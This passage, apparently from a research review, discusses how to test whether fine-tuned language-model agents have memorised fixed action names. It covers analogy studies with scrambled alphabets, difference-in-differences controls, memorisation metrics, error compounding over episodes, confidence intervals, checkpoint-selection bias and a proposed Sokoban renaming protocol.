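A similar argument followed over analogies. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved many analogy problems as well as people. Hodel and West (2023), in their *Response*, repeated some of the problems with a scrambled alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t. If "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", the last letter has moved one place along this alphabet, so "w b f z" should become "w b f t". GPT-3 did worse with the scrambled alphabet than with the normal one. Hodel and West also gave the problems to people, mainly to confirm that the new versions were reasonable.

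In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell scrambled between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet and checked comprehension by asking for the letter before or after a given one. In an earlier paper, they had found that three GPT models lost much of their accuracy with altered alphabets while people did not, according to the summary in Long, Xu and Parhi's *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026). Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models' ability to draw analogies is less general than people's.

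Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the scrambled problems also require counting, because a model has to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet. Language models were known to count badly. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code, which it used to find these positions, and significantly worse when it could not.

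Their argument about counting is plausible, but some of the improvement could have come from written reasoning. GPT-4 without code was told to give only the answer, whereas the version with code usually reasoned at length before answering.

Long and colleagues have since tested newer models on the same scrambled alphabet. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort solved 99% of the problems with one-letter steps and 97% of those with two-letter steps. GLM-5.3, an open model from Zhipu AI, solved 59% and 30%. In an earlier study, people solved 51.5% of the problems with two-letter steps. The alphabet has been public since 2023, so some models may have seen it in training.

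The reply by Webb and colleagues applies less well to the Sokoban test, where a model only has to look up one of four commands, than to planning problems with every name scrambled. In both cases, a test of memorised commands needs to measure how much harder the new names make the task for a model that has not memorised the old ones.

### Controls for linguistic difficulty

The most direct control is to test the same model before fine-tuning, with the same new names. A different model that hasn't been fine-tuned is a poor substitute, because the effect of renaming varies so much between models and environments. In the AgentBench tests by Gu and colleagues, replacing action names with symbols cut GPT-5-mini's WebShop score from 36.2 to 1.25 but did not lower GPT-3.5's. In SciWorld, replacing them with synonyms raised GPT-5-mini's score from 62.4 to 75.3.

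With scores from before and after training, a tester can calculate a *difference in differences*. This is the change caused by renaming after training, minus the change caused by renaming before training:

$$D = \left(s_{\text{new}}^{\text{after}} - s_{\text{old}}^{\text{after}}\right) - \left(s_{\text{new}}^{\text{before}} - s_{\text{old}}^{\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the score with the old or new names. For Qwen3-8B in SciWorld, averaging over synonyms and symbols gives:

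| | Old names | New names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.1 | 53.0 | −7.0 |
| After training | 86.2 | 63.3 | −22.9 |

So $D = -22.9 - (-7.0) = -15.9$, or −15.8 from the unrounded figures. The trained model lost about 23 points and the untrained model lost about 7, so about 16 points of the loss appeared with training.

This calculation assumes that renaming would lower the model's score by the same number of points before and after training if training had not made it more dependent on the old names. That may be wrong, because a model with a low score has fewer points to lose. In AgentGym's WebShop, renaming lowered Gemma3-4B's score by 14.5 points before training (from 28.3 to 13.8) and by 23.0 after (from 85.8 to 62.8), so $D$ is −8.5, which suggests that training made the model more dependent on the old names. But the share of its score that it kept after renaming rose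 from 49% before training to 73% after, which suggests that it became less dependent. For Qwen3-8B in SciWorld, both measures suggest that training increased dependence, with the share falling from 88% to 73%.

$D$ is also noisier than a single score because it combines several. In an environment with only 20 pass-or-fail tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. If the errors are independent, $D$ has a standard error of about 19 points, which is larger than most of the effects in these studies.

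A comprehension check can show whether a model understands the mapping. For Sokoban, the tester could ask "Which number means left?" or, closer to the real task, name the correct move and ask only for the command. A model that passes the check and still fails the puzzles has not simply misunderstood the prompt, but it may be unable to plan with the new names, as DeepSeek-R1 was. A failed check can also mislead, because a model fine-tuned to answer only with direction words might answer "Left" to almost any question.

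Training the same base model on varied mappings is another control, and it gives the clearest answer for Sokoban. After this training, Lin and colleagues' Qwen model did almost as well with digits as with the usual direction words, even without written reasoning. Digits therefore add very little difficulty for a model of this size that has practised using a mapping. They could have been harder for the model trained on fixed commands, which had no such practice, but its high score in the fake environment shows that the new prompt did not stop it from planning.

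## What can a pass or a failure show about memorisation?

Researchers who study fine-tuned agents use the word "memorise" in three ways, and renaming the actions tests only one of them.

Chu and colleagues define memorisation as the ability to produce near-exact copies of training examples. A researcher could test for this by giving a model the start of a training example and checking whether it writes the rest word for word. Chu and colleagues instead change the card values or the turning commands. Their definition hardly applies to answer-only Sokoban, because every correct response is one of four words and so matches many training responses exactly.

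For Xie and colleagues, a model has memorised a puzzle if it solves the puzzle but fails after a small change to it. In their knights-and-knaves puzzles, they replaced all or part of what one person says, so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Their memorisation score is

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{CR}),$$

where Acc is the share of original puzzles that the model solves and CR is the share of those that it also solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 60 of the 90 after the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 60/90) = 0.3. A model that solves nothing scores 0, so a low score is a sign of reasoning only if accuracy is high.

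Fine-tuned models had memorisation scores of about 0.5 on the eight-person puzzles they had trained on, but they were also learning to reason. Their accuracy on new puzzles kept rising as their memorisation scores rose. After answer-only training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none.

The frozen-prompt hypothesis of Lin and colleagues uses memorisation in a third sense, in which a model treats an instruction that never varied in training as a constant. A renaming test can detect this kind of memorisation, but not the other two. A researcher who calculated LiMem for Lin and colleagues' answer-only Qwen model, with the numerical renaming as the small change, would get 0.98 × (1 − 0) = 0.98, close to the maximum, even if the model had never seen any of the boards.

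To test whether a model has memorised a board, the tester has to change the board. On the board in the first section, one step up solves the puzzle. If the tester moves the target to the square on the right of the box, the player has to walk left, walk up and then push the box right. A model that had memorised "Up" for the original board might still go up.

### Four explanations of a failure

If a model fails that original board under the numerical mapping, where the right answer is "1", the failure has at least four possible causes.

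| Explanation | Possible output | Measurement that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats its old words | Up | A count of old words in the responses, if it is close to zero |
| It misreads the mapping | 3, because it takes 3 to mean up | A check that names the move and asks only for the token, if the model is nearly always right |
| It breaks the output format | 1, but outside the answer markers | The share of responses from which the program can extract an answer, if it is close to 100% |
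| It has lost its skill at the puzzle | 3, because it wants to go left | Its score on the same boards with the original commands, if it is still high |

An agent can output "3" because it misread the mapping or because it planned badly, so the output alone does not show which error it made. Instruction validity does not distinguish "Up" from an unreadable answer, since both count as invalid.

A high score with the original commands rules out a general loss of skill, but the model might still plan badly whenever the prompt looks unfamiliar. A high score in the fake environment rules out that explanation too. A low score there is harder to interpret because the model may mix old and new words, so the tester also needs to count how often it uses the old ones.

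*ToolRobustBench* (2026) applies a similar diagnosis to software tools, looking for the earliest stage at which a model goes wrong: choosing a tool, matching the call to the interface, filling in its parameters or handling the result. In Sokoban, the stages would be choosing a direction, translating it and writing the answer. An answer-only model outputs a single word for all three, so the tester has to ask about each stage separately.

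### What a pass leaves open

A model that passes a renaming test may still have memorised its boards. It could recall "up" for a familiar board and then look up the token that replaces it. This is a real possibility because the puzzles are small. An empty 6×6 room allows at most 16 × 15 × 15 = 3,600 placements of the box, the player and the target with the box off the target, and Lin and colleagues' training set has 3,981 pairs of a board and a move. Inner walls allow many more layouts, but they do not report how many test boards also occur in the training data.

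The model may also rely on other parts of the prompt staying the same. Even with prompt diversity, Lin and colleagues vary only the command names and keep the map key, rules, rewards and answer markers fixed. A model trained this way could handle "lamp means Up" and still fail if the prompt used B for boxes or asked for answers in square brackets.

A renaming test also does not show whether the model can follow a rule that changes what an action does. If the prompt allowed the player to pull boxes, a model might translate every command correctly and still plan as if pulling were impossible. Testing this requires a separate experiment, because a new rule changes the solutions and perhaps the difficulty.

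### How small slips add up

Suppose a board takes 10 moves, the model uses a valid token with probability 0.9 each time, and one invalid response ends the episode. If the slips are independent, the chance of getting through all 10 moves is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

So about 65% of episodes end early, although the model follows the mapping nine times out of ten. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same probability model to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls to $s$. With step accuracy $p$, the length is about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. For a success rate of 50%, this gives about 7 steps at an accuracy of 0.9 and 69 at 0.99.

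Retries change the result greatly. The table shows the share of episodes in which the model makes 10 valid moves, assuming each attempt is independent.

| What happens after an invalid response | 90% of responses valid | 50% of responses valid |
|---|---|---|
| The episode ends | 35% | 0.1% |
| The model gets one retry per move | 90% | 6% |
| The model loses one of its 30 steps | over 99.9% | 98% |

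If an invalid response only uses up a step in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban environment, a model could fail to use the new commands half the time and still solve most short boards. A high success rate would then hide how often the model failed to follow instructions.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent. If the model always picks the most probable token and the prompt has not changed, it will repeat an invalid answer until it runs out of steps. An error message changes the prompt and may help, but the shopping agent of Gu and colleagues kept writing "click" after receiving one.

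Mistakes may cluster because earlier errors make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, kept the total right through 15 turns less than half the time. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new ones. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this problem. Looking up a command is easier than keeping a total, but an agent that has already written "Up" several times may be more likely to write it again.

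A per-step score doesn't show how many episodes contain errors, because errors can cluster. Suppose 100 episodes have 10 responses each, and 100 of the 1,000 responses are invalid. If the invalid responses are scattered at random, about 35 episodes contain none. If they all fall in the same 10 episodes, the other 90 contain none. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful null model but not a confirmed law, and describes a pattern in which runs tend either to go well or to derail completely.

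Testers should therefore report scores both per step and per episode, since the two can differ widely. In Chu and colleagues' navigation test with images, the reinforcement learning agent got 45.0% of steps right under the new commands and the supervised agent got 2.5%, yet neither completed more than 1% of whole routes.

The tester also has to say how retries count. Chu and colleagues treat each attempt as a separate sample in their per-step score, so the same wrong answer given twice counts as two errors.

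### How much evidence do three mappings provide?

Lin and colleagues tested two puzzles, two base models and, in Sokoban, three fixed mappings. They acknowledge the small number of tasks and models as a limitation. Their tables don't give the number of test episodes or margins of error, and don't include results for the models before training.

With 100 episodes per split, which would fit scores with two decimal places, the uncertainty is easy to estimate. The usual 95% interval for a success rate $\hat p$ over $n$ episodes is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. For a score of 0, this gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if 100 failures proved that the model could never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval for small test sets. The Wilson interval contains every possible true success rate $p$ that satisfies

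$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The margin of error here depends on $p$ rather than the observed score, so the interval has nonzero width even when the score is 0.

Qwen with prompt diversity scored 0.89 on the numerical split. If that was 89 of 100 boards, the 95% confidence interval is 81% to 94%, compared with 0% to 3.7% for a score of 0 of 100. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

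These intervals describe how the model would do on more boards with the same mapping, not with other mappings. Qwen with chain-of-thought and fixed commands scored 0.80, 0.73 and 0.22 on the three renamed splits. If these were three random mappings, a standard 95% interval for the average over all mappings would be 0.58 ± 0.79, which includes every possible score. Testing more boards would not narrow this interval much, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only three mappings.

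Treating trials that share a prompt as independent can make intervals too narrow. Repeated trials shared a prompt in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models playing games, so the researchers also calculated intervals by resampling whole groups of trials. These intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the ones that treated every trial as independent.

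It is therefore better to use many mappings with a few boards each. Suppose the true success rate is 80% and the correlation between two episodes with the same mapping is 0.2. With 1,000 episodes, 10 mappings with 100 boards each give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, while 100 mappings with 10 boards each give about 4. A list of 100 words allows more than 94 million ways to name four directions, so there are enough mappings to do this.

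### Choosing the checkpoint on the test

Lin and colleagues chose the checkpoints with the highest average over splits that they also report (all but the fake environment). Their models may therefore look better than they are, because which checkpoint has the highest average depends partly on chance.

A rough calculation suggests that luck in selecting the best checkpoint raises the reported scores by about 2.6 percentage points on average, which is small compared with a rise from 0 to 89%. The calculation assumes 15 equally good checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 80% on all seven Sokoban splits, and 100 boards per split. Each checkpoint's average over the splits then has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the best of the 15 averages will be about 1.7 standard errors too high on average.

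The bias could be larger if scores vary a lot during training. One checkpoint may do well with digits, letters and the particular mixture of symbols in the Random split, but worse with other names. Choosing that checkpoint fits the result to those three mappings. Developers also could not choose it this way if they did not yet know the new commands.

Gu and colleagues warn that choosing a checkpoint by the original score alone can instead favour an agent that depends more on its old action names. A tester can avoid both problems by choosing the checkpoint with one set of new mappings and reporting results on another.

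### A protocol for Sokoban

A stronger version of the experiment could work as follows.

1. **Mappings.** Draw 120 random one-to-one mappings from digits, letters, invented strings and unrelated words, and list the directions in a random order each time. Use 20 mappings to choose the checkpoint and 100 for the results. Add the nine swaps in which "Up", "Down", "Left" and "Right" all change their meanings, and report them separately, because they also conflict with ordinary English.

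2. **Boards.** Give each of the 100 mappings 10 boards of its own, and run every board with both the original and the new commands. Exclude any board that matches a position in the training data, including positions from the middle of a solution.

3. **Untrained control.** Run the same tests on the model before fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues' base models struggled to earn any reward before training, so their success rates may have little room to fall. The control therefore also needs the share of valid tokens and the check that names a move and asks for its token.

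4. **Fake environment.** Run every renamed prompt again with an environment that accepts only the training commands. For the swaps, this environment gives the four familiar words their training meanings.

5. **Harder boards.** Repeat everything on a set of boards with a larger grid or a second box, including the combination of new commands and harder boards that Lin and colleagues' Sokoban test lacks. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy boards with the original commands and 80% with new ones, and 50% of harder boards with the original commands. If renaming costs the same proportion on harder boards, the model should solve about 44% of them with new commands. A much lower score could mean that it falls back on old words when planning is difficult, or that longer solutions give it more chances to slip. If it falls back on old words, the share of valid tokens per response will be lower on the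 harder boards.

6. **Records.** Save every response and count the correct new tokens, incorrect new tokens, old words and unreadable answers. State what happens after an invalid response. Report scores per response and per episode, with intervals from resampling whole mappings.

The test uses 1,000 easy and 1,000 harder boards, not counting the swaps and the choice of checkpoint. Two models (trained and untrained) each run every board three times (original, renamed and fake), which makes 12,000 episodes. With a limit of 30 steps per episode, that is at most 360,000 responses. Answer-only models give a single word per response.
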